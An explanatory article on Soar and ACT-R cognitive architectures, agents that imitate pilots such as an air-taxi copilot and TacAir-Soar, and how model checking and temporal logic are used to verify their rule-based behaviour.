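# Cognitive-architecture agents that imitate human experts, and how they are verified

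## Cognitive architectures, expert imitation and verification: the basic ideas

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes, modeled on human cognition, that runs the knowledge a programmer supplies for a task. Since the 1990s, researchers have used such architectures to build programs that do the work of skilled people, especially pilots. More recently, they have tried to prove that these programs behave as intended.

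One of the programs is a copilot for air taxis. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a situation it has to handle. The aircraft is flying among tall buildings, which interfere with satellite signals, and its GPS position drifts away from the positions given by a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's accelerations and turns. The program compares the three positions, marks GPS as unreliable, works out the position from the other two instruments and notifies the pilot. The pilot makes the final decision to accept or reject this reading. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues built a later version with NASA funding, described in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025). This version never alerts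 the pilot to a normal error and always alerts the pilot to a safety-critical one. For errors in between, it learns from the pilot's earlier answers whether to interrupt.

A good human copilot makes the same judgement. The designers based the program's conduct on Crew Resource Management, the training in which airline crews learn to share information and to settle who decides. The program therefore waits for an acknowledgement, as a trained first officer would. This is an example of expert imitation, which means designing an agent to reproduce a skilled person's decisions, and sometimes also their reasoning, timing and errors. But resembling a good copilot doesn't establish whether the alert will appear every time the error is dangerous, or whether the program could ever change sensors after the pilot has said no.

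### The fixed part and the written part

Allen Newell, the psychologist and computer scientist who did most to establish the idea, compared an architecture to hardware and its contents to software. Laird (2022) similarly separates the two in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explaining that an architecture is not a method for solving a particular problem and that every agent in Soar, one of the two oldest and most widely used architectures, runs on the same underlying code. Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* that an architecture produces behaviour only once someone adds knowledge and skills to it.

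The other leading architecture, ACT-R, illustrates this division. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, describe how Dario Salvucci wrote down knowledge about driving (what lanes and other cars are, when and how to turn) and ran it on ACT-R, with the architecture's simulated eyes and hands connected to a car simulator. Without changing the architecture, Salvucci could then add knowledge about dialling a telephone and predict how dialling would disturb the driving.

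In a cognitive architecture, working memory is the agent's current store of perceptions, goals and conclusions. A production rule is an if-then rule that applies when its conditions match working memory. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) gives a teaching example in which working memory has two entries, "hungry" and "thirsty", each with the value yes or no. If hungry is yes, the agent eats, which sets hungry to no. If thirsty is yes, it drinks. If both are yes, it eats first, and when both are no, it stops.

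If both start at yes, the agent eats, drinks and stops. That sequence results from which rules match memory at each moment and from the priority for eating; no line of the program specifies it. The behavior of three rules is easy to predict, but skills take far more. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) estimates that writing recursive computer programs takes about 500 rules.

The two architectures represent this knowledge differently. ACT-R selects among individual rules by comparing a number called utility, so the modeller makes the agent choose to eat by giving the eating rule a higher utility. Soar selects among operators, which are candidate actions or reasoning steps, and uses separate rules to propose, evaluate and carry them out.

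### From thinking aloud to Soar and ACT-R

Production rules entered psychology as a notation for what people did while solving problems. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) trace this history in *In Pursuit of Mind*. Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, wrote the Logic Theorist, which produced its first proof of a theorem in August 1956. They then compared it with transcripts of people talking aloud while working on logic problems. The people were more goal-directed than the program, so in 1957 the three began the General Problem Solver, which selects actions that can reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal.

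More transcripts revealed another gap. In puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where the solver must replace each letter with a digit, many choices had little to do with the distance to the goal. They depended on small, separate pieces of knowledge that applied whenever the situation fitted. Newell and Simon charted each person's path through the puzzle and noted the conditions and the step taken at every decision. Together, these notes formed a list of if-then rules. Such rules are still called "productions", the name the logician Emil Post used for rules of this form in 1943.

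Newell lectured on production systems at Stanford in 1967, and two members of the audience, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, adopted the rules for DENDRAL, the forerunner of all expert systems. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar, whose first version dates from 1982, as a general problem-solving system. At first they aimed only for performance, but they later saw that the design also had many of the properties a model of human thought needs. John Anderson instead started with a 1973 theory of human memory and added production rules, an idea he borrowed from Newell. After several revisions, the theory became ACT-R in 1993.

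By the late 1990s a Soar program named TacAir-Soar was flying simulated military aircraft. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that about three hundred cognitive architectures existed, at least a third of them active. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere published what is now called the Common Model of Cognition, which outlines the structure that Soar, ACT-R and similar systems share.

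### Explaining people or doing a job

Someone who writes rules for an architecture may be building a cognitive model, which is meant to explain human behaviour, or an agent, which is meant to do a job. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes modelling as the primary goal of ACT-R and building capable agents as the primary goal of Soar, though researchers have used each for both purposes.

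A model of human thought and an agent built to do a job may look the same as software, but they are judged by different standards. The model should match how people behave. Anderson's group, for example, measured how long college students looked at each symbol of an equation while solving it. The first few symbols took around 400 milliseconds each, of which Anderson attributes 300 to looking and encoding and 100 to one production rule. A symbol that needed two rules took about 500. The match should extend to mistakes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that architectures that aim at human-like thought should make the errors people typically make in the same situation, but such errors are unwanted in an agent that works as a copilot.

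ACT-R confines working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, whereas Soar's working memory has no size limit. Laird observes that the lack of a limit makes complex agents easier to build, but also makes Soar less likely to capture how people manage a limited short-term memory. This trade-off is awkward for agents that imitate experts, because their designers have to choose which human traits to keep.

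Other kinds of software can take over part of a pilot's work. An autopilot's control law is a formula. To hold an altitude, it might set the climb command to *K* × (target altitude − measured altitude), where *K* is a constant the engineer picks, and recompute it many times a second. Engineers have good mathematical methods for showing that such a loop is stable. But the formula does not include whether the altimeter is working or whether the pilot has been told.

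A classical expert system does contain that kind of knowledge, in if-then rules much like Soar's. R1, a commercial system from the early 1980s, took a customer's order for a computer and worked out the configuration. In a typical expert system, each rule ties a condition to an action, and the program selects and fires one rule at a time. In Soar, many rules fire in parallel and contribute evidence for or against an operator. If the evidence does not settle the choice, the agent reaches an impasse and starts a subgoal to resolve it. The distinction is not sharp, though, since Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom rebuilt part of R1 in Soar in the mid-1980s.

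A neural network trained on recordings of pilots would not need written rules. Training adjusts many numerical weights until the network's outputs resemble what the pilots did, so it can pick up habits that no pilot could put into words. But no single weight stands for "GPS is unreliable", so a reviewer has little to read. Soar's rules have the form of logical statements, which is one reason Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose Soar for the copilot. However, Kotseruba and Tsotsos judge rule-based systems strong at planning and reasoning but weaker at perception and at coping with a changing environment. Ustun and colleagues add that the well-known Soar and ACT-R characters in simulations, including pilots, had neither probabilistic reasoning nor learning.

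### Verification, validation and why testing runs out

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation shows that the requirements, or the model, fit the real purpose. For example, one of the copilot's requirements is that the sensor in use should not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. Verification checks that the program obeys this rule. But the pilot may be wrong, so the rule may be unwise. Judging that is part of validation and cannot be done by analyzing the code. For a cognitive model, validation mostly means comparison with human data.

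Ganeriwala and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that the field's usual checks, comparison with human behaviour and inspection by experts, do not always catch subtle flaws in an implementation. One of their examples is an ACT-R model of a puzzle in which the solver measures out a volume of water with two jugs. Because ACT-R does not evaluate the long-term outcome of a move, the model can keep returning to earlier states unless someone adds a planning mechanism. A comparison with human solutions might miss this flaw if the model happened not to loop in the trials.

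Exhaustive testing is impractical even for a small part of an agent. The alerting function of the later copilot, for example, has three sensors, four ranges of error for each, and a pilot who may agree, disagree or give no answer. That makes 4³ × 3 = 192 possible inputs at a single step and about 260 billion sequences of five steps. At a thousand tests a second, the full set would take more than eight years, even without varying altitude, speed, throttle and phase of flight. Testers therefore pick the cases that seem to matter, and a fault can survive in a combination that nobody thought of. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, called scenario-based testing of autonomous software very inefficient because the range of possible situations is very large and testers cannot control it from outside.

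Real-world trials are slower still. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite a prediction that a self-driving car would need billions of miles of realistic driving before anyone could trust its safety statistics. They still consider field testing necessary at some point, but look to simulation and formal proof to reduce how much is needed.

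### Model checking on a two-state system

Model checking automatically analyses a formal model to decide whether a property holds in all the model's reachable behaviour. The model lists the states a system can be in and the steps it can take between them. A toy version of the copilot's alert needs only two states, "settled" (no alert is open) and "waiting" (an alert is open and the pilot has not answered).

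| State now | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| settled | the sensors agree | settled |
| settled | the sensors disagree and an alert appears | waiting |
| waiting | the pilot answers | settled |
| waiting | the pilot does not answer | waiting |

The property comes next, and ordinary logic is a poor tool for it because it has no notion of before and after. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. In the common variety, linear temporal logic, G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". The requirement that the pilot eventually answers every alert becomes

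G (waiting → F settled)

or, in words: at every moment, if an alert is waiting, then at some later moment it is settled.

To check the property, a checker can start in "settled" and collect every state it can reach, which here means both states. It then searches for a loop that violates the property, one that the system can enter with an alert open and follow forever without settling the alert. The last row of the table is such a loop, so the property fails. The checker prints a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the property: settled, waiting, waiting, waiting, and so on.

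No test could have established this failure, because however long a tester watched an unanswered alert, the answer might still have come later. Violations of properties of the form "this never happens" are easier to establish by testing, since each occurs at a definite step and so has a finite counterexample.

One way for the designer to address the counterexample is to assume that pilots always answer, but the property then holds only if that assumption does. Another is to set a time limit, as in the later copilot, where the program can switch to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds. The program then doesn't have to wait indefinitely, but this somewhat weakens the principle that the pilot decides.

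Real agents have far too many states to list in a table. nuXmv, a symbolic checker that recurs in work on Soar, represents whole sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing each state. It can also handle systems with integer and real-valued quantities, which have infinitely many states. In Wang and Pinto's terms, simulation tests a system in a given set of scenarios, whereas formal analysis proves a property for every environment in the model. If the model leaves out something that the real program does, the proof does not cover it.

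Researchers have tried to apply such methods to cognitive architectures since at least 2006, when Macklem and Mili proposed a language for specifying cognitive models and algorithms for checking models against those specifications. Automatic translation from Soar into a model checker's language dates from 2018. In 2019 Langenfeld and colleagues translated ACT-R models into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and could detect deadlocks and faulty rules. Progress is still uneven. In a 2026 paper, Ganeriwala and colleagues translated three toy models, including the hungry and thirsty agent, into nuXmv's language by hand. They left out Soar's learning and the random element in ACT-R's memory, and did not run the automated verification.

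## How a decision cycle turns rules into behaviour

A proof about an agent must account for when its rules run as well as what they contain. Soar fixes the timing with a five-phase decision cycle that repeats until a rule halts the program or someone interrupts it. In the input phase, sensor data enter working memory. In the proposal phase, rules interpret the data, propose operators and compare them. The decision phase selects one operator, the application phase carries it out, and the output phase sends commands to the outside world.

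### The takeoff rule

The copilot for air taxis has a short rule that proposes an operator named takeoff. In Soar's notation, with longer variable names than Bhattacharyya and colleagues use, it reads:

```
sp {propose*takeoff
   (state <state> ^name takeoff
                  ^flight-mode vertical
                  ^io.input-link.flightdata <data>)
   (<data> ^throttle {<reading> < 0.9})
   -->
   (write (crlf) |Throttle| <reading>)
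   (<state> ^operator <op> +)
   (<op> ^name takeoff)}
```

The rule's conditions are above the arrow and its actions are below it. Words in angle brackets are variables. The rule applies to a state named takeoff whose flight mode is vertical. The simulated aircraft, an AgustaWestland AW609, rises like a helicopter and then flies like an aeroplane. The dotted path leads from the state to the flight data that arrive from the simulator. The braces let the rule both store the throttle reading under a name and require it to be below 0.9, on a scale that ends at 1.0. If all the conditions hold, the rule prints the reading and proposes the operator. The plus sign marks the operator as acceptable, which means it is a candidate but has not yet been selected.

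Soar stores working memory as triples of an identifier, an attribute and a value. Just before takeoff, the relevant ones might be:

```
(S1 ^name takeoff)
(S1 ^flight-mode vertical)
(S1 ^io I1)
(I1 ^input-link I2)
(I1 ^output-link I3)
(I2 ^flightdata F1)
```

Soar generates identifiers such as S1 and F1 while it runs, so a rule has to refer to them through variables. Every triple must connect to a state, here S1, through a chain of links. Soar deletes any triple that loses this connection.

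### One cycle, phase by phase

The takeoff rule only proposes the takeoff operator. For the trace, we assume that the agent also has an application rule that commands a throttle of 0.95 when that operator is selected.

| Phase | What happens | What enters working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A Java program passes on the simulator's throttle reading | (F1 ^throttle 0.6) |
| Proposal | The takeoff rule matches and fires | (S1 ^operator O1 +) and (O1 ^name takeoff) |
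| Decision | O1 is the only candidate, so Soar selects it | (S1 ^operator O1) |
| Application | The application rule matches and fires | (I3 ^set-throttle 0.95) |
| Output | The Java program collects the command for the simulator | nothing |

In a larger agent, many rules can match during the proposal phase. They all fire in parallel, and their conclusions may let further rules match, so firing continues in waves until nothing changes. According to Laird, the first wave usually adds conclusions about the situation, for example that an object less than 8 inches away is close enough for a robot to pick up. Later waves propose operators and then evaluate them. A rule can also fire for several objects at once, so a robot looking at three stacked blocks gets three proposals, each to unstack a different block.

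Soar's rules can fire in parallel, but the decision phase can select only one operator for a state at a time. Soar can therefore draw many conclusions in one cycle but take only one deliberate step.

### Conclusions that lapse and changes that last

Suppose the throttle reading reaches 0.95 a few cycles later. The takeoff rule no longer matches, so Soar withdraws the proposal the rule added, which also ends the selection of O1, without needing a separate rule to cancel takeoff. The throttle command, however, stays on the output link until a rule removes it.

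A rule's changes last if its conditions test the selected operator and its actions do not propose one. Any other rule's conclusions hold only while its conditions do. Steps that change the world need lasting effects. In the Soar manual's toy-blocks example, a robot may put block A on block B only if B is clear. Once A is there, B is no longer clear, so if the change lasted only while its conditions held, the move would undo itself.

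An agent can repeat a command unintentionally because a rule fires once for each match, and a new sensor value counts as a new match. When the throttle reading goes from 0.6 to 0.7, Soar withdraws O1 and the takeoff rule proposes a new operator with the same name. Selecting that operator makes the application rule fire again, so the agent would issue the same command twice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that their copilot repeated operations, which they traced to the delay between a command from Soar and its effect in the simulator. They stored a copy of each command to prevent repeats until the command had taken effect.

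Soar also rechecks the choice of operator during the application phase. If the application rule changed the flight mode from vertical to horizontal, Soar would withdraw the takeoff proposal and end the phase at once, even if other rules for that operator had not yet fired.

### How preferences settle a choice

When several operators are candidates, the decision procedure chooses between them using preferences, which rules create to indicate the operators' merits. It goes through the preferences in a fixed order and stops when it has selected an operator or cannot continue.

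| Preference | Symbol | Effect, in the order Soar considers it |
|---|---|---|
| Require | `!` | The operator wins outright, unless another rule also requires a rival or prohibits this one |
| Acceptable | `+` | The operator becomes a candidate |
| Prohibit | `~` | The operator drops out, and not even a require preference can get it selected |
| Reject | `-` | The operator drops out |
| Better, worse | `>` or `<` with a second operator | The worse of the two drops out |
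| Best | `>` | Candidates without this mark drop out |
| Worst | `<` | The operator drops out if any candidate lacks this mark |
| Indifferent | `=` | Soar may pick at random among such candidates |
| Numeric | `=` with a number | The number biases that pick |

Soar compares pairs of candidates before it looks for a best one, so if one rule marks takeoff as best and another marks a sensor report as better than takeoff, the report wins. The Soar manual acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, but argues that a comparison of two options should outweigh a judgement about one.

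The difference between reject and prohibit preferences matters for safety. Soar looks for required operators before it considers rejections, so a reject preference does not stop an operator that another rule requires. If a rule prohibits the required operator, Soar selects no operator and reports a failure. A designer who needs to always rule out an operator therefore has to prohibit it.

### A competing operator and an impasse

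The copilot could also have a second proposal rule, which proposes an operator named report-sensor whenever the GPS error exceeds its limit. In a cycle where the throttle is at 0.6 and the GPS error is over that limit, the proposal phase produces two acceptable candidates, O1 (takeoff) and O2 (report-sensor). No rule compares them, so both pass every filter. No rule marks them as indifferent either, so Soar declares a tie at the last step.

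If the programmer had marked flying and reporting as indifferent, Soar would have chosen between them at random, with no impasse. A Soar tutorial uses this contrast to introduce planning. Its program for the two-jug puzzle initially marks the operators as indifferent. When the reader deletes that mark from the proposal rules, the program reaches a tie impasse at its first decision.

Soar represents the resulting subgoal as a new state. For the copilot's tie, the notation in the Soar manual's chapter on syntax gives:

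```
(S2 ^type state ^impasse tie ^choices multiple
    ^attribute operator ^superstate S1
    ^item O1 O2 ^item-count 2 ^quiescence t)
```

The new state, S2, records that the impasse is a tie, that it concerns the choice of operator in S1, and which operators tied. The last entry records that the proposal phase in S1 had finished. Rules can test these entries like any other part of working memory. For this tie, a programmer might write a rule that makes report-sensor better than takeoff if the aircraft's altitude is 0. The rule adds that preference to S1, Soar selects O2 there, and it then removes S2 and everything in it that does not belong to S1.

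The agent can also use slower methods in the subgoal. If it has rules that predict each operator's effects, it can simulate both operators in S2 and compare the results, so Soar needs no separate planning module. Operators in a subgoal go through the same decision cycle, and if another impasse occurs there, Soar adds another state below S2.

Besides ties, Soar detects several other failures:

- *Conflict.* One rule ranks A above B and another ranks B above A.
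- *Constraint failure.* Rules require two operators at once, or require and prohibit the same one. Further preferences cannot resolve this, so an existing one has to lapse.
- *State no-change.* No rule proposes an acceptable operator.
- *Operator no-change.* Soar has selected an operator, but the available rules do not complete it.

A no-change impasse can reveal a gap in the rules. Suppose one rule handles throttle readings below 0.9 and another handles readings above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, neither rule proposes an operator, and if no other rule does, the agent has none to select. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found this same gap at 0.9 in their agent and report that the throttle value went past 1.0 as a result.

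Other impasses are harmless. If the copilot has commanded more throttle but the reading stays at 0.6 for a few cycles, the takeoff operator stays selected but no rule is left to fire. Soar then registers an operator no-change impasse, and the usual response is to wait.

Subgoals can also become out of date. If the GPS error clears while the agent is deliberating in S2, the proposal for report-sensor lapses, takeoff is the only candidate left, and the impasse disappears without the subgoal having resolved it. The problem is harder when the subgoal has stored a lasting conclusion. The Soar manual gives the example of an exploration robot that decides on a distant destination because its power reserves are full. If the reserves then fail, the decision could remain in place even though the reason for it is gone. In older versions of Soar, programmers had to foresee every such dependency. They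 missed some, and agents failed in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce. Current versions record which facts in the higher states each lasting conclusion depends on. If one of those facts changes, Soar discards the whole subgoal and starts again.

### Chunking: a new rule from a subgoal

When a subgoal produces a result, Soar can turn the reasoning behind it into a new rule, known as a chunk. In the copilot's tie, the result was the preference for report-sensor over takeoff. Soar finds the rule that created this preference and collects the elements that rule tested. Elements of S1, such as the altitude, become conditions of the new rule. Soar traces elements that exist only in S2 back to whatever produced them, until only facts from higher states remain. The chunk would be roughly "if takeoff and report-sensor are both candidates and the altitude is 0, report-sensor is better than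 takeoff." The next time both operators appear on the ground, the chunk fires in the proposal phase and no tie occurs.

The chunk learned from a tie is an evaluation rule. In other impasses, the agent learns an application rule if it works out in a subgoal how to carry out an operator, or a proposal rule if it works out which operator to propose.

Laird reports that the current version of chunking guarantees rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the subgoal and no more general than that reasoning supports. The guarantee does not cover the reasoning itself, so if the reasoning was wrong, the chunk will repeat the error, and faster. Chunking also often replaces particular values with variables so that a rule covers similar cases. According to the manual, this sometimes generalises too far, and programmers can mark a value to keep it fixed.

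Soar does not learn from every impasse. It builds no chunk if the impasse went away because the outside world changed. It also builds none if numeric preferences decided a step in the subgoal, since the same situation might then lead to a different result next time.

### Reinforcement learning: numbers from reward

A numeric preference contains an estimate of the reward that will follow if Soar selects a certain operator in a certain situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the estimate after each use. In the standard form of one method that Soar supports, called SARSA, the update is

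*Q* ← *Q* + *α* (*r* + *γQ′* − *Q*)

where *Q* is the current estimate, *r* the reward just received, *Q′* the estimate for the next operator selected, *α* the learning rate and *γ* a discount on future reward. If *Q* starts at 0, *α* is 0.2, every reward is +1 and the next operator's value is 0, the estimate goes to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and approaches 1.

The later copilot learns in this way when to warn of a sensor error. Ganeriwala and colleagues trained it in 2025 with a scripted pilot instead of a person. The agent received +1 when its decision to warn or stay silent matched the script, and −1 when it did not. They tried several policies for turning the estimates into choices, among them the Boltzmann distribution, under which

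*P*(warn) = e^(*Q*(warn)/*T*) / (e^(*Q*(warn)/*T*) + e^(*Q*(silent)/*T*))

The temperature, *T*, sets how much the agent experiments. Suppose training has given warning a value of 1 and silence a value of −1. The agent then stays silent about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only about once in 3,000 decisions at 0.25. The team also tried simulated annealing, which starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

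Soar uses these numbers only if the other preferences have not already settled the choice. A programmer can therefore write fixed rules against dangerous actions and leave the rest to learning. The later copilot follows this division, with fixed responses to normal and safety-critical errors.

### The same decision in ACT-R

An ACT-R model of the same pilot would represent the situation in its buffers, each of which holds one record. The goal buffer might contain "takeoff, vertical" and the visual buffer the throttle reading. A single rule would then test both buffers and move the throttle, combining the knowledge that Soar divides between proposal, evaluation and application rules.

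ACT-R fires only one rule at a time. If a rule for reporting the sensor also matches, ACT-R chooses between the matching rules by how well each matches and by utility, which it learns from reward much as Soar learns its numeric preferences. The competition does not lead to an impasse or a subgoal. Laird points out that ACT-R can express such a choice only through utility, whereas Soar can also mark one option as better than another or as a last resort.

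Small buffers also mean that an ACT-R model has to fetch many facts from long-term memory, one at a time. What it retrieves, and how quickly, depends on activation, a number that rises with recent and frequent use. In the standard equations, and leaving out noise and the influence of context, a fact used *t*₁, *t*₂, … seconds ago has the activation

*A* = ln(*t*₁^−0.5 + *t*₂^−0.5 + …)

and takes *F*e^−*A* seconds to retrieve, where the modeller fits *F* to data. A pilot who last used a throttle limit 16 seconds ago would need 4*F* seconds to recall it. If the pilot had used it again 4 seconds ago, the time would fall to 1.33*F*.

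A modeller can add up the times of such steps to predict response times and compare them with people's. In models of human behaviour, Laird allows about 50 milliseconds for selecting and applying one deliberate action, half the time Anderson allowed for a rule in the equation-reading experiment. If recalling the limit takes 200 milliseconds, and the rules that request it and act on it take 50 milliseconds each, the response takes about 300 milliseconds, plus the time for the hand to move.

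A memory experiment modelled in both ACT-R and Soar shows how activation affects timing. People learn sentences such as "A hippie is in the park" and later judge whether a test sentence was among them. They take longer if they have learned more places for the hippie. When Ganeriwala and colleagues (2026) modelled this task, ACT-R produced the delay by itself, because each fact receives less activation when there are more of them. In Soar, they had to add the delay by requiring extra decision cycles whenever several memories matched. This extra work would be unnecessary for a copilot that only has to make the right decision, but a designer who wants to imitate a pilot's timing gets more help from ACT-R.

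ACT-R also learns new rules by merging two rules that fire in succession. The merged rule starts with a low utility and must form several more times before ACT-R chooses it over the originals. Soar's learned rules, called chunks, take effect as soon as they form. Laird notes that researchers who wanted Soar to match human skill learning closely had to change the architecture so that chunks also need repetition.

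### What helps a proof and what gets in its way

Several features of the cycle suit formal verification. The takeoff rule's conditions are explicit tests on named quantities, so a translator can carry them over to a model checker almost word for word. Because operators have names, an engineer can state requirements about them, for example that Soar never selects takeoff while a sensor alert is open. The decision procedure is the same for every agent, so its logic needs to be modelled only once. Working memory shows the situation, the candidates, the selected operator and the cause of any impasse, but not why one candidate beat another, because Soar keeps all preferences except acceptable ones in a separate memory that rules cannot test.

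ACT-R is harder to fit into this form. In Ganeriwala and colleagues' 2026 hand translation, Soar's operators corresponded well to the explicit steps the checker needs. For ACT-R, the team had to simplify the parallel buffer operations and the utility-based choice, and they left out utility learning and changes in activation. Those are the parts of ACT-R that predict human timing and error, so a proof about the simplified model would cover little of what makes ACT-R a good imitation.

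Even in Soar, a rule's effect depends on the other rules. Adding the proposal for report-sensor stopped the takeoff rule from leading to takeoff, although the takeoff rule itself had not changed. Rules can also stall the whole agent. If a rule concludes X whenever X is absent, adding X makes the rule stop matching, so X is retracted, the rule matches again, and the proposal phase never ends. A reviewer who reads rules one at a time can catch this loop in a single rule, but may miss it when it runs through several.

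Impasses create new states while the program runs, and the rules do not limit how many. Model checking therefore requires either a limit on the depth of the stack or a proof that the agent never reaches an impasse. The full set of preferences is also hard to translate, and the copilot's translator reduces it to two levels, operators with priority and operators without.

Numeric choice involves chance, so an agent using a Boltzmann policy at any temperature above zero may fail to warn, however well it has been trained. An engineer can prove that the agent always warns only where fixed preferences decide, and can otherwise give only a probability. Learning changes that probability after each reward, and chunking adds rules that were not in the program when it was checked. Programmers can switch chunking off for the whole agent or for particular states, so that only the checked rules run.

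## Building an agent that flies like a pilot

Soar supplies the decision cycle, but someone still has to write the rules, and people who can fly a fighter rarely write software. The job therefore usually takes a pilot to explain the task and a knowledge engineer to turn the explanation into rules. Van Lent and Laird explain in *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* that this is slow because the pilot has to organise and describe everything relevant in enough detail for a program. Some of what a pilot knows may be impossible to describe.

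### From a pilot's account to rules

TacAir-Soar, which flies simulated military aircraft, is the best-known result of this kind of work. Its engineers drew on interviews with experts and on military doctrine, the written guidance on how forces should fight. To build such an agent, engineers divide a mission into goals, and each goal into smaller ones, until they reach something the aircraft can do in one step, such as turning to a new heading. For each piece, they must find out when a pilot would start it, what the pilot would do and how the pilot would know it was finished.

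Fighter pilots like to approach an enemy aircraft about 10 kilometres to one side of its line of flight. This makes it easier to identify the aircraft by eye, and to turn back and attack again if it gets past. A rule that steers the agent's aircraft to this distance needs only the distance itself, the circumstances in which a pilot would want it and a test for having reached it. But an agent built without the pilots' reasons cannot tell when those reasons no longer apply.

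Once the agent flies, pilots watch it and judge whether its manoeuvres fit a plan an expert might follow. Their comments lead to revisions. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that program managers improved TacAir-Soar by sitting in on training debriefings and asking pilots about its aircraft's actions.

An engineer can also build an agent from recordings of a pilot's flights instead of the pilot's explanations. Van Lent and Laird describe a 1992 experiment in which Sammut and three colleagues had an expert fly a simulated Cessna 30 times along one fixed flight plan. They recorded the instruments and controls about 20 times a second and used a learning program to turn the records into decision trees, which are branching series of tests that end in a control setting. The first attempts failed because a pilot responds differently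 to the same readings depending on the current goal. The team then divided the flight into seven stages and used the program to produce a separate tree for each of the four controls in each stage. The resulting 28 trees took off, followed the plan and landed. They flew more smoothly than the expert because they did not reproduce the expert's constant small corrections, but they worked only for that flight plan and that aircraft.

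Van Lent and Laird's own program, Observo-Soar, learns Soar operators instead of trees. The expert performs the task and tells the program the current goal. The program compares the expert's actions with those its own rules would have produced, and treats a difference as a possible error in the rules. An engineer still has to define the vocabulary the program uses to describe the situation.

### A cockpit made of numbers

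In the early 1990s, the US military could run networked battles with about 1,000 simulated vehicles, and it was planning a 1997 exercise with about 50,000. It could afford roughly 1,000 human participants, so computers had to control the rest. The existing software could carry out simple manoeuvres but left the finer decisions to human controllers, who needed about six months of training and could still lose control of a large force at the height of a battle. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began work on TacAir-Soar in 1992 to create simulated pilots that needed no human controller.

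The ModSAF simulator models each aircraft with its radar and weapons. The agent connects to ModSAF through an interface that imitates a cockpit but passes on numbers and symbols instead of images, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet rather than a picture of an altimeter. In 1995 the agent received 50 inputs about its own state and up to 13 more for each aircraft it detected. It could send 26 types of command, such as changing speed, switching the radar mode, firing a missile or talking on the radio. The developers tried to limit the inputs to what a real pilot could perceive and restricted the simulated aircraft to turns that a human body can withstand. They also built a mouse-driven display on top of the interface and found that people could fly the aircraft effectively with it.

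At first, TacAir-Soar's rules calculated each enemy's bearing and lateral separation from raw positions every time an aircraft moved. This was too slow, so the developers moved the calculations into ordinary C code in the interface. They pointed out that designers of real fighters similarly leave such calculations to the instruments. But anyone who wants to prove something about the agent's behaviour then has to model that code too, or assume it is correct.

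By 1995, TacAir-Soar had about 1,700 rules and 200 operators. That is more than three times as many rules as Anderson estimated for writing recursive programs. A team had spent about two years on the project, including the time to learn about air combat and build the software around the agent. All the agents had essentially the same rules, but a briefing before each flight gave each agent its mission, aircraft and role. The developers could also disable some of an agent's knowledge to make it a less competent pilot.

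### One intercept, from mission to turn

Suppose two F-14 fighters are patrolling to protect an airfield when two MiG-29s approach. The agent that leads the F-14s has received rules of engagement, which require it to identify an aircraft as hostile before firing, and commit criteria, which tell it to intercept only aircraft that approach the airfield. It detects the MiGs on its radar, identifies them as enemies and sees that they are heading for the airfield, so it begins an intercept. Shortly afterwards, Soar has selected six operators, each in a subgoal of the one before:

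| Operator | Why it is still active |
|---|---|
| execute-mission | The period for protecting the airfield is not over |
| intercept | The MiGs are neither destroyed nor driven away |
| employ-missile | The F-14 cannot fire from its present position |
| get-missile-LAR | The F-14 is outside the launch acceptability region, from which a missile can be effective |
| cut-to-LS | The lateral separation is not yet 10 kilometres |
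| just-turn | This operator sends the new heading to the aircraft |

Each subgoal comes from an operator no-change impasse, which arises because no rule completes a task such as an intercept in one step. TacAir-Soar normally divides tasks this way, so a model checker would need a limit on the depth of the stack.

While the F-14 turns, rules keep testing whether each operator is complete. When the separation reaches 10 kilometres, cut-to-LS ends, Soar removes the subgoal below it, and an operator that maintains the separation takes over. When the F-14 reaches a firing position, get-missile-LAR and everything below it end, and the agent can launch its missile. The agent then turns the F-14 partly away from the target to slow the approach while its radar continues to guide the missile. The MiG's missiles have a shorter range, so the F-14's missile should arrive before the MiG can fire.

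The agent doesn't plan this sequence in detail, because any turn by the MiGs would make such a plan useless. It commits only to passing them on a particular side, and its rules adjust the heading as the MiGs move. The developers also gave the agent enough knowledge to choose between operators without extensive planning. Working out a choice in a subgoal takes extra decisions, and the agent may not have time for them when a missile is coming.

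Soar could not maintain a second stack when an agent had two unrelated tasks. For example, the F-14's agent might need to interpret a manoeuvre by the MiGs while it was still turning into position. The developers handled this by placing an interpret-maneuver operator below "just-turn", at the bottom of the existing stack. Soar treats anything lower in the stack as dependent on what is above it, so a change higher up could delete the interpretation even though the tasks were unrelated. To reduce this risk, the developers usually limited the added task to one operator that finished within a single decision.

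### Tracking the battle and taking orders

The MiGs' agents cannot detect the missile, which is too small for their radar. But they can see the F-14 make the kind of turn that usually goes with a launch, and they recognise it, so they act as if a missile were on its way. One MiG turns in a full circle. When it flies at right angles to the F-14's radar beam, the radar loses it, and the missile loses its guidance.

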